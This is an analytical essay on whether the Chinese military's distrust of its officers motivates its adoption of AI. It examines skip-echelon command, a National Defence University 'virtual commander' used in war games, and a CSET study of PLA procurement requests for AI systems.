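In skip-echelon command, a senior headquarters gives orders directly to low-level units, bypassing the officers in between. Kania cited this practice in her 2017 argument about why the PLA might want AI. She wrote that PLA commanders already preferred to keep decisions at high levels, and that new information technology made it easier for them to micromanage. A general could now reach a single unit, or even a single weapons system, directly. She thought the practice could be a symptom of an immature bureaucracy and of distrust of subordinates.

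Skipping levels could also have causes other than distrust. A general may do it because the target is politically delicate, because minutes count, or because new technology lets him see a single tank and he is tempted to intervene. That temptation isn't unique to China. *Empowered edge versus the centralization trap*, a 2024 Breaking Defense article on whether the United States or China will make better use of AI in command, warns that AI tempts any headquarters that can see the whole battlefield to micromanage.

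Kania's source for skip-echelon command is a January 2007 PLA Daily article about trends in training. It predates Xi's rule, the "Five Incapables" and the theatre commands, which the PLA set up in 2016. Kania also notes that very few analysts have written about Chinese command culture. Skip-echelon command is therefore weak evidence for the first of the four links, that leaders doubt their officers, which the PLA's published self-criticism supports much better.

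### What skipping a level removes

Imagine a theatre headquarters that commands three group armies. Each group army has six brigades, each brigade has four battalions, and each battalion has three missile batteries, which makes 216 batteries in all. The headquarters wants an enemy airfield out of action by noon. In this invented chain of command, the decisions might fall as follows:

| Decision | Ordinary command | Skip-echelon command | Skip-echelon command with AI |
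|---|---|---|---|
| Which airfield to hit | Theatre | Theatre | Theatre |
| Which brigade gets the task | Group army | Theatre | Theatre, from options that software drafts |
| Which battery fires, and when | Brigade | Theatre | Theatre, from options that software drafts |
| Where to launch from | Battalion | Theatre | Theatre, from options that software drafts |
| Whether to fire when the order comes | Battery commander | Battery commander | Battery commander, or nobody if the launcher is autonomous |

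A theatre commander who skips levels and sends an order straight to a battery takes decisions away from the group army, the brigade and the battalion. Their officers can no longer delay or soften the order, but they also can't correct it, even though the battalion commander may know, for example, that the road to the launch site flooded last night. The battery commander can still report a fault or refuse to fire, and skipping levels doesn't prevent either.

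The theatre commander also has limited attention. Spending five minutes on each of the 216 batteries would take him 18 hours. He can skip levels for a few targets he cares about, but he can't run a whole war that way, which is one reason armies have brigades and battalions.

AI could relax that limit. Software could process the reports from every battery, match batteries to targets and draft the orders, and the theatre commander would only have to approve the plan. Kania mentions a similar idea on a smaller scale, a 2016 patent from China's National University of Defense Technology for a system that lets one operator control several drones. An autonomous launcher would instead remove the battery commander's chance to refuse.

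### From distrust to machines

Kania connects distrust with AI in two places, each time with a different doubt in mind. In her discussion of skip-echelon command, the doubt is mostly about the quality of the PLA's people and bureaucracy. The PLA was recruiting better-educated officers and soldiers and improving the political work meant to keep them loyal, but problems persisted, and AI might appeal as a way around them.

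Later, comparing the PLA with the American military, she comes closer to discussing loyalty. She thinks the calls for better ideological work, the constant repetition that the "Party commands the gun", and the anticorruption campaign reflect a relative lack of trust in personnel, which could make AI seem more reliable.

She then quotes Bob Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, who predicted that authoritarian regimes that see people as "weaknesses in the machine" would drift towards total automation. Like Horowitz, Work was speaking about such regimes in general, so his prediction is not evidence about China in particular. It also suited the American strategy he had promoted, which treated the quality of American personnel as the country's main advantage.

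Her Chinese sources don't fully support the argument. For the idea that AI could get around human problems, she cites an article about small, scattered units, published on a Chinese military website in July 2017. Its writers imagined AI helping these units with their missions, and even with ideological work and psychological counselling. But if the Party used software to give these soldiers political lessons, it would be trying to keep them loyal rather than replace them.

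A better source is General Li Qiaoming, who then commanded the army's forces in the Northern Theatre. In March 2017 he wrote that big data would make command more "scientific" and help to overcome the fog of war. Kania suggests that this faith in science, combined with the habit of centralizing, could lead the PLA's leaders to rely on AI more than on human judgment. This gives some support to the second link, that leaders consider machines more dependable. But enthusiasm for data like Li's is a possible motive for adopting machines that doesn't depend on distrust of officers, so it weakens the fourth link, that leaders would adopt machines because of their doubts.

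Kania describes a command system that bears on the third link, that machines do work officers used to do. Liu Zhong's team at the National University of Defense Technology had reportedly completed the system by December 2015. Some units received it, at least as an experiment. Chinese media praised Liu for giving commanders an "external brain", a phrase that describes helping commanders rather than replacing them. Kania uses "could" throughout and calls her analysis somewhat speculative.

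### Why the same habits might keep machines out

Kania thought the leadership's reluctance to delegate might extend to software, and she illustrated that reluctance with the forces the leadership controlled most closely. The Central Military Commission directly controlled the Strategic Support Force, which handled space, cyber and electronic warfare, and it seemed to have similar control over the country's missiles. Partly because of this reluctance, she thought the PLA was unlikely to move to full autonomy soon.

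The leadership still skips levels of command. Kania (2025), in *Command Confrontation*, reports that it has since broken up the Strategic Support Force and placed each of the three forces that replaced it directly under the commission. A Party that organizes its forces this way seems unlikely to accept machines that choose their own objectives, but it might still want machines that only the commission can command, since those would be under the same kind of control as the missiles.

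In 2017 Kania added that the human and bureaucratic problems that make AI attractive could also hinder the PLA in adopting it. One difficulty is the need for more skilled operators. Unreliable data could be another. In the invented chain of command, software can choose well among the 216 batteries only if it has accurate data on where each one is and how many working missiles it has, and much of that data comes from the battalions. If a battalion commander pads his reports, the theatre commander can bypass him when giving orders but still depends on him for the facts. Sensors could replace some of the reports, but someone in the battalion would probably have to maintain the sensors.

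She also warned that AI could make micromanagement and mistrust worse. A theatre commander with a live picture of every battery would notice every small mistake and be tempted to step in. If he chose the launch sites himself, his battalion commanders would never learn to choose them well, and their next mistake would confirm his low opinion of them. He might then buy more machines to make up for a weakness that the earlier ones had helped to cause.

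By June 2025 Kania's emphasis had changed. In *Command Confrontation*, written for a series on NATO's digital capabilities, she treats the "Five Incapables" as a problem the PLA has tackled with training. It runs realistic exercises against specialized opposing units and tries to help lower-level commanders make better decisions. She says the progress of the past decade "should not be dismissed". Command remains centralized at the strategic level, but the PLA also wants front-line commanders to use "subjective initiative" when a battle becomes confused. She thinks the theatre commands are training to combine centralized command with this initiative.

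The argument from distrust does not appear in the 2025 paper. The paper is short and is about what Chinese command systems can do to NATO, so the omission isn't a retraction. But the paper leaves open how much initiative junior commanders really have. Her source for the value of initiative is a PLA Daily article from November 2024, which is good evidence of what the PLA endorses, but not of what happens when a battalion commander disagrees with his brigade commander.

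### Corruption and the "command brain"

Meia Nouwens, a specialist in Chinese defence policy at the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, states the loyalty version of the claim more directly than Kania did. In *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2025), she writes that if corruption continues to plague the PLA's high ranks, especially in the services that matter most to its key missions, its leaders could seek AI-enabled command and control to overcome potential disloyalty.

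She published this in October 2025, before the fall of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli. Anyone who accepts the charges against them should agree that her condition has been met. But because she says only that it "could" happen, no later event would prove her wrong. A more testable claim would be that the PLA will introduce AI command systems first in the services the purges hit hardest, such as the Rocket Force, and give officers there less power to override them.

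Nouwens's version of the claim fits the accused generals better than one about software for brigade commanders would. She describes a "command brain", an AI system for battlefield command that PLA researchers see as the next development, though a distant one. It could operate at a theatre headquarters and take some wartime decisions away from a general whom Xi did not trust. It would not stop him selling promotions in peacetime, which is closer to what the Party says its disgraced generals did.

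Nouwens also lists political risk, bias, unreliability, and a shortage of trustworthy data and talent as obstacles. These count against the second link, because a leader who knew about them would have little reason to think the machine more dependable than the general. She also expects a command brain to raise the risk of escalation, because people would not understand how the PLA had reached its decisions or what data they were based on. Xi might not understand the machine's decisions either, whereas he can question a general about a strange order and threaten him if the answer is unconvincing.

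The corruption cases support the first part of her conditional claim. The rest is a prediction about motive, and she says outsiders lack the reliable information to measure how far the PLA has adopted AI.

### A substitute for war experience

The PLA has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing’s War Strategy* (2025), China has turned to AI as a "combat substitute", using war games, predictive models and planning algorithms to make up for its officers' lack of combat experience.

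This version of the claim is about competence and hardly involves distrust. Xi can worry about his officers' lack of war experience without thinking any of them stupid or disloyal, and he has never commanded in a war either. The machines would also be a substitute for experience rather than for officers. An officer who plays a hundred realistic war games may become better at his job and so harder to replace.

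Nouwens notes that simulation would both train forces that have never fought and produce data for an eventual command brain. Officers who practise against the computer may thus be helping to train software that could eventually help replace them. But an army without combat experience has to guess what to put in its simulations, and software trained on them would reproduce those guesses. The officers, who have no combat experience either, would then have trouble judging whether its advice was any good.

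Like Jaehwan Lim, the Foreign Policy Research Institute worries that false reports could spoil the data for military AI. It adds that a system trained on such reports could make the PLA look readier for a war over Taiwan than it is. Kania cites a 2022 PLA Daily article on a related danger in the command post, the "cocoon room effect", in which algorithms feed a commander more and more of the same kind of information until he mistakes it for the whole battlefield.

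Nobody disputes that the PLA lacks recent war experience, so the institute's version starts from an accepted fact. But it gives few sources for its claim that China already relies too heavily on AI, and its warnings are mostly reasons why replacing human judgment would be a mistake. China's leaders could still make that mistake, but the second link is less likely if Xi's advisers understand these problems as well as American analysts do.

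### Chinese arguments for pushing authority down

Many PLA writers want technology to give junior commanders more authority. Kevin Pollpeter, a China specialist at the American research organization CNA, told Breaking Defense that PLA writings on "informatization", the spread of networks and digital information through the force, are "very much geared towards pushing authority down to the lowest levels". He was less sure that this would happen. In the PLA writings on AI that he has read, the machine is often a sort of chief of staff in a command post. It generates options within parameters set by the commander, and the commander decides.

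That chief of staff could also serve at a lower headquarters. Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, suggested that forward command posts could use AI to plan complex operations without large staffs, which are slow and easy to hit. In the invented example, a battalion commander with such software could do planning that once needed a brigade's staff, so software that might have reduced the commander's authority would increase it. Purchases of planning software are therefore poor evidence for the substitution claim unless it is clear which headquarters gets the software and who approves the plans.

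Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga, a researcher at RAND, agreed that some PLA texts discuss the idea of AI helping front-line commanders make decisions, but he could not tell whether senior leaders gave such ideas any weight. Breaking Defense itself infers from the PLA's self-criticism that top leaders will be reluctant to delegate.

The most detailed Chinese case for delegation discussed in Larry Wortzel's *The PLA and Mission Command* (2024) is a 2022 article by four mid-ranking PLA officers. It appeared in *China Military Science*, the journal of the Academy of Military Sciences, which directly advises the Central Military Commission. The officers traced mission command through more than a century of American army manuals, from 1905 regulations that told commanders not to instruct subordinates in how to carry out their orders to manuals from 1982, 2003 and later. They implied that the PLA should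 study the idea and perhaps adopt it.

They also quoted Engels to the effect that people's will and bravery win wars, not weapons, which conflicts with the idea of replacing officers with machines. Wortzel, a retired US Army colonel, thinks the officers quoted Engels, Mao and Xi to protect themselves from criticism for praising a Western method. If he is right, the quotations are weak evidence of what the officers believed, though they suggest that the officers thought it risky to recommend delegation.

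Wortzel found other Chinese support for the idea. A 2021 PLA Daily article said that a superior should define the purpose of an operation and subordinates should choose the means. In a 2018 exercise, trainee sergeants and corporals ran an entire missile-firing unit, whereas earlier trainees had only followed an instructor's orders at their own posts. The paper called this a "baby step". But a PLA manual on joint mobile ground operations urges commanders to be flexible without mentioning mission command. Wortzel concludes that the PLA has not formally accepted the doctrine. Wirth thinks it has, but that Xi's centralization hinders it. They agree that officers have little of this freedom in practice.

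Wortzel blames the Party's system of control. Under the American manual of 2003, mission command requires trust and mutual understanding, but in the PLA a political commissar controls the commander's promotions and keeps a file on his political reliability. A commander who departs from his orders to achieve their purpose risks his career if the commissar disagrees. Wortzel expects officers and soldiers to increasingly follow central orders and depend on automated decision-making, which would expose the PLA to enemy interference and cyberattack.

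Most of his evidence concerns the Party's control over officers, so it supports the forecast that officers will get little discretion more strongly than the forecast that machines will take over their work. The Party could refuse to delegate to either, keeping people in charge at a central headquarters and accepting that they will sometimes be slow.

That works only while the headquarters can reach its units. PLA doctrine for fighting an advanced enemy, often called systems destruction warfare, aims to break the links between the enemy's headquarters and its forces by jamming, hacking or bombing them. PLA planners must expect the enemy to try the same. If jamming cut off the theatre headquarters in the example, each of the 216 batteries would be on its own. The four officers of 2022 would presumably want each battery's commander to act on what he knew of his superior's purpose. If the substitution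 claim is right, the Party would rather load the launcher with instructions beforehand. But if the Party feared an unauthorized launch more than a failure to hit an airfield, it might prefer the battery to wait until the link was restored, which would require neither a trusted officer nor a clever machine.

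## The "AI commander" built at the National Defence University in 2024

The best-known Chinese attempt to put software in supreme command was in a war game. In June 2024 the South China Morning Post reported that engineers led by Jia Chenxing had built a "virtual commander" at the Joint Operations College of the PLA's National Defence University, in Shijiazhuang. It held supreme command in large simulated wars involving every branch of the PLA.

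The newspaper said the team had revealed the project in a journal paper that May. The published version is dated 1 February 2025, so the newspaper probably saw an earlier one. *Virtual commander’s operational decision-making model based on thinking simulation* (Jia, Ming and Ge, 2025) presents the program in its abstract as a "feasible solution" to the difficulty of running joint war games without people. The abstract gives no win rate or comparison with human generals.

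Most of the other details come from the newspaper and from websites that reworded its article, so they deserve some caution. In January 2024 the same newspaper reported that a Chinese military laboratory's AI was connected to Baidu's language model, and Baidu's shares fell 11.5 per cent in a day. That story also relied on a paper in *Command Control and Simulation*, which published Jia's work. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* argued that the paper described no military AI and was disastrously written. The abstract of Jia's paper does confirm the main point of the June story, that the team modelled a commander for joint campaigns.

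### How the program imitates a general

Jia and colleagues based the program on a theory of "natural decision-making", which describes how experienced people such as fire officers choose under time pressure. They notice that a situation resembles one they have met before, recall what worked then, and act on the first plan that seems good enough, usually without comparing every option.

According to Casawi's *World's First AI Military Commander Developed and Confined in a Chinese Lab*, a lightly reworded copy of the newspaper's article, the program works in much the same way. If a simulated landing force lost two transport ships, the program would search its stored cases for a similar loss and might find one in which the commander sent his reserve to a second beach. If the second beach was still within reach, the program would adapt that plan and issue the orders without checking whether another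 plan was better.

A method like this depends heavily on the stored cases. In *From Chess to Warfighting*, Hsieh (2021), a researcher at a Taiwanese defence institute, explains that most war-gaming AI at the time relied on knowledge and rules that experts had entered in advance, and coped badly with situations the experts had not foreseen. Jia's program reportedly learns from its own victories and defeats, which should help, but only with situations that the simulation can produce.

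The EurAsian Times' *China Unveils World's 1st Virtual Military Commander* quotes the engineers describing the program's initial personality as that of a calm and steadfast strategist who makes no emotional or impulsive decisions. They can change this personality when an experiment requires it. The newspaper's article used two famous generals, the daring Peng Dehuai and the cautious Lin Biao, to illustrate the range of possible styles. The EurAsian Times went further and wrote that the program has "various avatars" that imitate such men, but no quotation from the team supports that.

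The newspaper said the program copied human commanders "in all ways", including their flaws. Forgetting is the only flaw the press accounts explain in any detail. The engineers limited the size of the program's knowledge base, and when it is full, the program discards some of what it has learned. After losing a fleet to a decoy, the program might therefore be fooled by the same decoy again.

Engineers who want an AI to win usually try to prevent forgetting. Hsieh describes how DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained AlphaStar to play the strategy game StarCraft II. A program that learns by playing against itself can forget how to beat strategies it has already defeated, and then keep cycling through the same ones. DeepMind avoided this by having AlphaStar continue to play against old strategies. Jia's team added forgetting on purpose, which makes sense only if they wanted a realistic general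 more than an unbeatable one.

### Too few generals for the war games

Jia and colleagues say they built the program because existing simulations of joint operations had no commanders who could make intelligent decisions. War games that cover a whole campaign need someone to respond when the plan goes wrong. Casawi says the PLA has too few senior commanders with time to play in many of these games. The program can take a general's place when he is busy.

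This explanation is believable because testing a plan takes many games, so even an army that trusted its generals completely would want software for it. Suppose one landing plan would win 60 per cent of its games and another 50 per cent. If officers play each plan ten times, there is about a 41 per cent chance that the worse plan will win at least as many games as the better one. Playing each plan 400 times would reduce that chance to less than half a per cent, but a general playing one game a day would need 800 days.

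The same purpose explains why the program should have human weaknesses. A plan that works only if the commander never forgets anything is a bad plan for an army with human commanders, and engineers who tested it with a perfect general would overestimate its chances. They might even use the program to find plans that could work under the kind of commander that the "Five Incapables" describes, although they would first have to make their calm strategist much less capable.

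Distrust might still have contributed to the shortage. Wirth argues that the PLA cannot become good at joint operations until a new generation of commanders takes over, so officers who could play the supreme commander well were probably scarce already. The purges since 2023 have removed some of the most senior ones, and each removal makes a stand-in more useful. But that would show only that the PLA needed the program because it had dismissed generals it distrusted, not that it wanted software to do their jobs in a war.

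The PLA is also expanding war games for its human officers. A Chinese state media report, Huanqiu's *从手工到智能 我军兵棋系统迈向“人机协同”新阶段* ("From manual to intelligent: our army's war-gaming systems enter a new stage of human-machine collaboration"), described demonstrations by 20 units and academies in Henan province during the first year of large-scale trials of war games across the armed forces. The stated purpose was to let commanders learn to fight without going to war. More such games would give human commanders more practice, and would also create more uses for a virtual commander, as an opponent or a stand-in.

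### Prophet and War Skull

The virtual commander had a forerunner at the same university. In September 2017 a program called Prophet 1.0, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, beat human teams there seven games to one without human help, and that December it won another round three to one. The Jamestown Foundation's *Learning Without Fighting*, a 2019 article by Kania, calls it an initial "AI commander". The later project therefore stands out for the rank it gave the software. Jia's team pointed out that the US Army's equivalent served only as a commander's "virtual staff", whereas their program made the final decisions for the whole operation.

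War Skull, a war-gaming system developed by the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, has a different aim. According to *A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming* by the retired Taiwanese colonel Chang Chih-wei (張志威, 2026), its builders wanted it to coordinate forces quickly and precisely, and to depend less on human experts. They trained it on records of games between people and on games it played against itself. In a simulated sea battle connected with a national competition in 2020, enemy fighters tried to overwhelm its fleet. Without human instructions, it divided the defence between the ships' missiles and its remaining aircraft, and used decoys to make the enemy waste ammunition.

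War Skull would be a better model than Jia's program for a leader who wanted to replace officers, because its builders did not set out to preserve human weaknesses. But they did not advertise it as obedient, and a Chinese military website praised its second version for moving from "sitting and waiting for orders" to "taking the initiative". A leader might welcome this if the machine used its initiative only to carry out his plan. If it found a way to win that he would have forbidden, he would have the same problem as with an independent-minded general.

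It is also uncertain how well War Skull would work in a real war. Defense One's *New products show China's quest to automate battle* mentions the risk that in complex situations it could behave in unpredictable ways that nobody designed. Chang writes that the system took part in the PLA's Joint Sword-2024 exercise around Taiwan and in coast guard patrols near the island of Kinmen. That would be important evidence of use outside the laboratory, but his only source is an opinion column, and he does not say what the software did. It could have done anything from planning routes to replaying the exercise afterwards.

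### A commander confined to the laboratory

The South China Morning Post wrote that China forbids AI to lead its armed forces and that the program was "strictly confined to a laboratory". It linked this to the principle that "The Party commands the gun", but that explanation is the reporter's, not a quotation from the engineers. Their abstract describes a component for simulations, which would stay in the laboratory even without such a ban.

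The rule may well be real, but this experiment is weak evidence of how strictly the Party would apply it, because nobody appears to have asked to use the program in a real headquarters and been refused.

The newspaper contrasted this with the front, where it said drones and robotic dogs were getting more freedom to move and more power to fire while people kept command at headquarters. It named no particular unit or weapon. The EurAsian Times attributed a similar statement to Jia's team, but as a forecast.

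Defense One describes a more definite case, a strike system from the Chinese arms manufacturer Norinco. In a PLA exercise, the system sent out drones, built a picture of the battlefield from their data, tracked targets, planned the strikes and distributed the firing information. According to a video at Norinco's stand at an air show in November 2024, it did almost all of this by itself, but it did not give the commands to fire. A company selling an autonomous system has reason to exaggerate its autonomy, so this limit is probably real. The system takes over the work of scouts and staff officers but not the power to fire, and whoever gives that command can still refuse.

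If machines gain more freedom at the front than at headquarters, distrust is only one possible reason. A drone that loses its radio link must act alone or become useless, while a general at headquarters usually has at least a few minutes to think. Keeping people in charge at headquarters also leaves power with generals, the group the Party has most openly accused of disloyalty.

### What the experiment says about distrust

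The virtual commander does training and planning work that generals were too few or too busy to do, and it takes no authority away from them. It satisfies the third link in the substitution claim, that machines do officers' work, only in the limited sense that it sometimes fills an officer's role in a war game.

It would also be an odd tool for a leader who wanted to escape his generals' failings, since its designers deliberately gave it one of them. He could still use it to study how a particular general might behave in a crisis, if engineers adjusted the program to resemble that general. He could do the same with an enemy commander, and Chang reports that PLA war games already use data to analyse how enemy commanders think. No source suggests anyone has tried this on the PLA's own generals.

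The experiment also did not test obedience. In the simulation the program is the supreme commander, so it has no superior to obey. To learn whether it was more obedient than a general, the engineers would have to give it orders that conflicted with winning, such as halting an attack that was about to succeed, and count how often it complied.

Later Chinese work has moved closer to battlefield use. Zhang, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Command-agent*, applied large language models to simulated warfare and command decisions. The Defense Post's *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation* describes a system that reportedly made decisions 43 per cent faster than experienced commanders in simulated amphibious assaults. It is meant to assist commanders under pressure, so it is closer to the decision-support systems that PLA units have asked to buy than to a replacement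 for a general. By April 2026 the South China Morning Post had run the headline "China deploys new battlefield AI in command tent", which Loosley (2026) lists as further reading in *China’s military mouthpiece said AI-driven warfare was at a “turning point”*. The system in the tent may only advise officers.

The judgment should change if a successor to Jia's program gave orders to real troops, even in an exercise, and the troops obeyed without waiting for a general's approval. The evidence would be nearly as strong if the general could overrule the program but had to justify each override to the Central Military Commission. Either arrangement would show officers losing authority to software. Distrust would be the likelier motive if this happened first in heavily purged commands and in decisions that were not urgent, such as which brigade to hold in reserve a week before a landing.

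## Procurement requests of 2023 and 2024 and the inference of distrust

If PLA units were buying software to take decisions away from officers, their requests to suppliers might show it. Probasco and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. Some were open tenders, and others were requests for price quotes or notices of what a unit intended to buy.

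To find them, the researchers searched a larger set of procurement documents for keywords and used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, to select the matches that concerned AI. The model also translated the documents into English and extracted the main details, and the researchers checked a sample of its work. They then read many of the documents themselves, consulting the original Chinese, and picked out those about command, communications, intelligence, surveillance and targeting.

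The 9,000 requests support the substitution claim less than their number suggests, because they include requests for hardware that might run AI and for collecting or labelling data. The researchers did not count requests by task, because some were too vague to classify and others covered several tasks. The total therefore doesn't show whether the PLA asked for 20 decision-support systems or 500.

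The study also excludes most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles, leaving them for planned later studies, and it found no requests for major weapons systems. It is therefore a poor test of whether leaders want weapons that cannot refuse to fire.

### What the units wanted

PLA units asked for software to recognize submarines by their sound, predict fog and tides at sea, translate Ukrainian documents, produce deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) and interfere with satellite signals. Little of this software affects an officer's authority. A program that finds a submarine in hours of sonar recordings saves an analyst time, but the captain still decides what to do about the submarine.

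The requests about targeting are similar. American doctrine divides targeting into six steps: finding a target, locating and identifying it, tracking it, choosing a weapon and a time, attacking, and assessing the damage. Most of the PLA's requests were for help with finding, identifying and tracking targets, and a few were for assessing damage. An officer has the most discretion in deciding how and when to attack, and the PLA showed much less interest in automating those decisions, at least in these documents.

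The requests for decision-support systems come closer to supporting the substitution claim. One was for software that would tabulate the time, place and circumstances of certain kinds of events and predict what would happen next. Tools like this would gather news reports, social media posts, business data and government information, and display the results on maps. For example, if protests were spreading near a foreign port, the software might forecast whether the port would close.

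Another request was for a system to help "operational-level commanders" plan their response to major events in China and abroad. The operational level lies between national strategy and individual battles, so these commanders would probably be generals at a theatre command or a group army. Probasco and colleagues do not describe the plans the software would produce.

A third request was for a system to control more than 80 airborne machines at once over distances of more than 200 miles. The researchers discuss it alongside other systems for coordinating autonomous machines, so the 80 are probably drones. This system would direct machines as well as advise a person, so it comes closest of the three to doing an officer's job.

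The study gives no deadline for any of these systems, but many requests in the collection allowed only three to six months. A company can build a prototype in that time, but the PLA could hardly test it, come to trust it and reorganize a chain of command around it.

### Where the claim about officers comes from

The study makes its strongest claim about officers in its opening summary. According to the summary, many armies are investing in decision-support systems, but the PLA has a special reason to want them, because it hopes they will make up for "perceived weaknesses in its officer corps". The later discussion says more cautiously that the PLA "may be particularly interested" in these systems because it lacks trust in its officers' decision-making skills. The word "skills" means the doubt is about competence rather than loyalty.

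Neither passage cites a procurement request. The summary gives no source for the statement, and the later passage cites only CSET's *The Obstacles to China's AI Power* (2024), a Foreign Affairs article by Sam Bresnick, one of the study's three authors. Bresnick may well have had good grounds for his view, and the PLA's published self-criticism is ample evidence that its leaders doubt their officers' competence. But the 9,000 requests add nothing to that evidence. The study and the earlier article are not independent sources for this view, because both express the same judgment.

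An earlier study, *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024), examined 59 Chinese military journal articles about obstacles to military AI but left out their discussion of the workforce. Many of the writers worried that AI systems were not trustworthy enough for war. If China's leaders share that worry, they are less likely to consider machines more dependable than officers.

### The stronger version in Foreign Affairs

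The three researchers went further in March 2026 in CSET's *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), an article for Foreign Affairs. They write without qualification that China's civilian and military leaders "do not trust the PLA's chain of command" and fear that an enemy will outmatch it in a fast-moving conflict. They are more careful about what follows, saying only that the PLA "may be tempted" to use decision-support systems as alternatives to its "weak, inexperienced officer corps".

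The study discussed compensating for officers' weaknesses, whereas the article discusses alternatives to the officers. A tool can compensate for a person's weakness without replacing him, as a calculator does for an accountant who is poor at arithmetic.

In context, the phrase about the chain of command mostly expresses doubt about competence, though on its own it could also be misread as a charge of disloyalty. The rest of the sentence is about losing to a faster enemy, and the later complaint is about weakness and inexperience. Nouwens connects decision-support systems with disloyal officers, but neither the study nor the article does.

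One passage in the article suggests that decision-support systems could help the PLA's own leaders anticipate an enemy's movements and potentially overcome their limited battlefield experience. These leaders would keep their authority while using the software.

The article draws on three years of requests and the study on two, so some of the article's evidence may be newer. But the article doesn't describe any request that mentions officers' failings.

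Others repeated the claim less carefully. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, a news summary of the article, has a heading about "a distrustful general staff", but the researchers described leaders who distrust the chain of command, which includes the general staff. The summary also says that AI systems "are meant to" make up for limited combat experience, while the article says only that they potentially could. Lim, however, replied that the PLA's own newspaper contains almost no support for the idea of substitution.

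### What a trusting army would ask for

The researchers themselves point out that many of the PLA's ideas resemble American programs. The PLA wants large numbers of small, cheap drones, as the Pentagon does under its Replicator Initiative. Some requests look "strikingly similar" to Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, an American effort to connect all the services' command centres, troops and weapons. In a 2024 podcast, *What China Thinks of Military AI with Sam Bresnick* (McBrien, Bresnick and Patja), Bresnick said earlier CSET research on Chinese procurement had found the same overlap, including in decision-support tools.

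Analysts don't generally attribute the American programs to Pentagon distrust of its officers, so a similar Chinese request is very weak evidence that the Party distrusts its own.

A request for planning software is weak evidence that the PLA distrusts its officers, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that distrust is one of the PLA's reasons for buying military AI. An army that distrusted its officers would have a 95 per cent chance of requesting such software, and an army that trusted them would have a 90 per cent chance, because most modern armies want it. Finding a request should then raise the estimate to only about 31 per cent. Hundreds more requests would add little if they all had the same ordinary explanation.

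The article does identify a difference between the two countries. American decision-support projects mostly deal with planning and managing forces. Thunderforge helps plan joint operations, the Maven Smart System is for targeting and for tracking battlefield events, and the Joint Fires Network connects commanders in the Pacific. The PLA is pursuing similar capabilities, but it also wants software that follows international news, identifies the political views of foreign populations and predicts unrest.

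This difference has more to do with foreigners than with the PLA's officers, and American commanders want forecasts too. Admiral Samuel Paparo told Silicon Valley executives that machine learning could help his forces anticipate competitors' actions, according to Hayley Wong of the South China Morning Post. He wanted this help because the United States was getting less warning of the PLA's actions.

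The article also contrasts a formal American rule with a guess about Chinese behaviour. The American military requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" from well-trained, experienced people, while the PLA may be tempted to rely on software. American officers short of time might be tempted as well, and the PLA has also published statements that people must decide.

The comparison shows only that a PLA request for an American-style command system would look much the same whether or not the PLA distrusted its officers. It doesn't prove that the PLA has the same motives as the Pentagon, because the PLA could copy the system and then use it to bypass officers it distrusted.

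How the PLA published these requests is a better clue. Probasco and colleagues think it wanted to attract commercial companies from outside the traditional defence industry. This makes sense for leaders who want good software quickly and think their officers are slow or inexperienced. It would be a strange way to replace disloyal officers, because the leaders would have to trust unfamiliar engineers not to hide a backdoor in the system. However, the leaders might keep their most sensitive purchases secret, and Probasco and colleagues' study includes no classified documents.

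### Who would use the software

The same software can strengthen an officer or bypass him, depending on which headquarters controls it. A brigade commander who controls the 80 drones has more discretion, because he can search a wide area and react to what he finds without asking the theatre command for aircraft. If the theatre command controls the drones instead, it can watch his whole area without relying on his reports and, if the drones are armed, attack targets there without consulting him.

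The requested range of more than 200 miles is consistent with control by either a headquarters or a brigade commander. It would let a headquarters stay far behind the front, but a brigade commander near the coast might also want to see far out to sea. In either case, pilots or drone operators could lose work to the system, and with it their chance to refuse an order.

Another request was for a "collaborative tactical cloud", a shared network linking reconnaissance with supporting fire. The word "tactical" suggests users fairly low in the hierarchy. A scout might pass a target straight to a missile battery, which would give the officers between them less chance to intervene but would shift power to people at the front rather than to Beijing. The request also emphasized quick response, which is some evidence that the motive was speed rather than distrust.

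The planning system for operational-level commanders is the most informative case because its intended users are known. If they are generals at theatre commands and group armies, they belong to the group whose loyalty the Party has most openly questioned. A leader who wanted to work around disloyal generals would be unlikely to give them better planning software unless it also let him monitor how they used it. The request makes much more sense as help for generals who lack experience or have too much information to process.

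Software that forecasts world events could support the claim better if it went to Xi and his staff, who would get a view of foreign crises that did not depend on what frightened officers chose to report. But the software would bypass intelligence officers and advisers, not the commanders of troops. Foreigners could also deceive it more easily, because an enemy could flood social media with false signals, according to CSET's article.

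Probasco and colleagues discuss several of these systems under the heading of "cross-echelon" command, which involves several levels of headquarters. The term could cover a theatre command sending orders straight to a missile battery, or a battalion, a brigade and a theatre command all seeing the same map. None of the requests they quote is for software to send orders past an intermediate headquarters.

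Bresnick's *China Bets Big on Military AI*, published by CEPA, argues that centralized decision-making may also inhibit the PLA's use of decision-support systems. If a battalion's software produces a plan in one minute and the battalion then waits an hour for approval, most of the benefit is lost. The leadership could solve this by letting the battalion commander approve the plan himself, or by moving the software to the headquarters that approves it. Only the second would support the substitution claim.

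### Watching officers instead of replacing them

The requests that most strongly suggest distrust are for watching people. One was for an AI tool to screen the online activity of thousands of people on popular Chinese apps for gambling, gaming and the use of VPNs, which can get around China's internet censorship. Another was for the ability to recover deleted information from phones and search payment records for signs of gambling. A third was for "scoring of and early warning about personnel", based on the dangerous websites they had registered on, including online lenders and adult sites that could expose them to extortion.

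Probasco and colleagues could not tell whether the people under surveillance would be members of the PLA, civilians or someone else. If they were ordinary officers, the requests would help fill a gap in the evidence about the Party's doubts about loyalty, most of which concerns senior generals. Even then, the requests would be modest evidence, because any army with secrets has reason to worry about people a foreign spy could blackmail or bribe, and an officer with gambling debts may still obey every order in a war.

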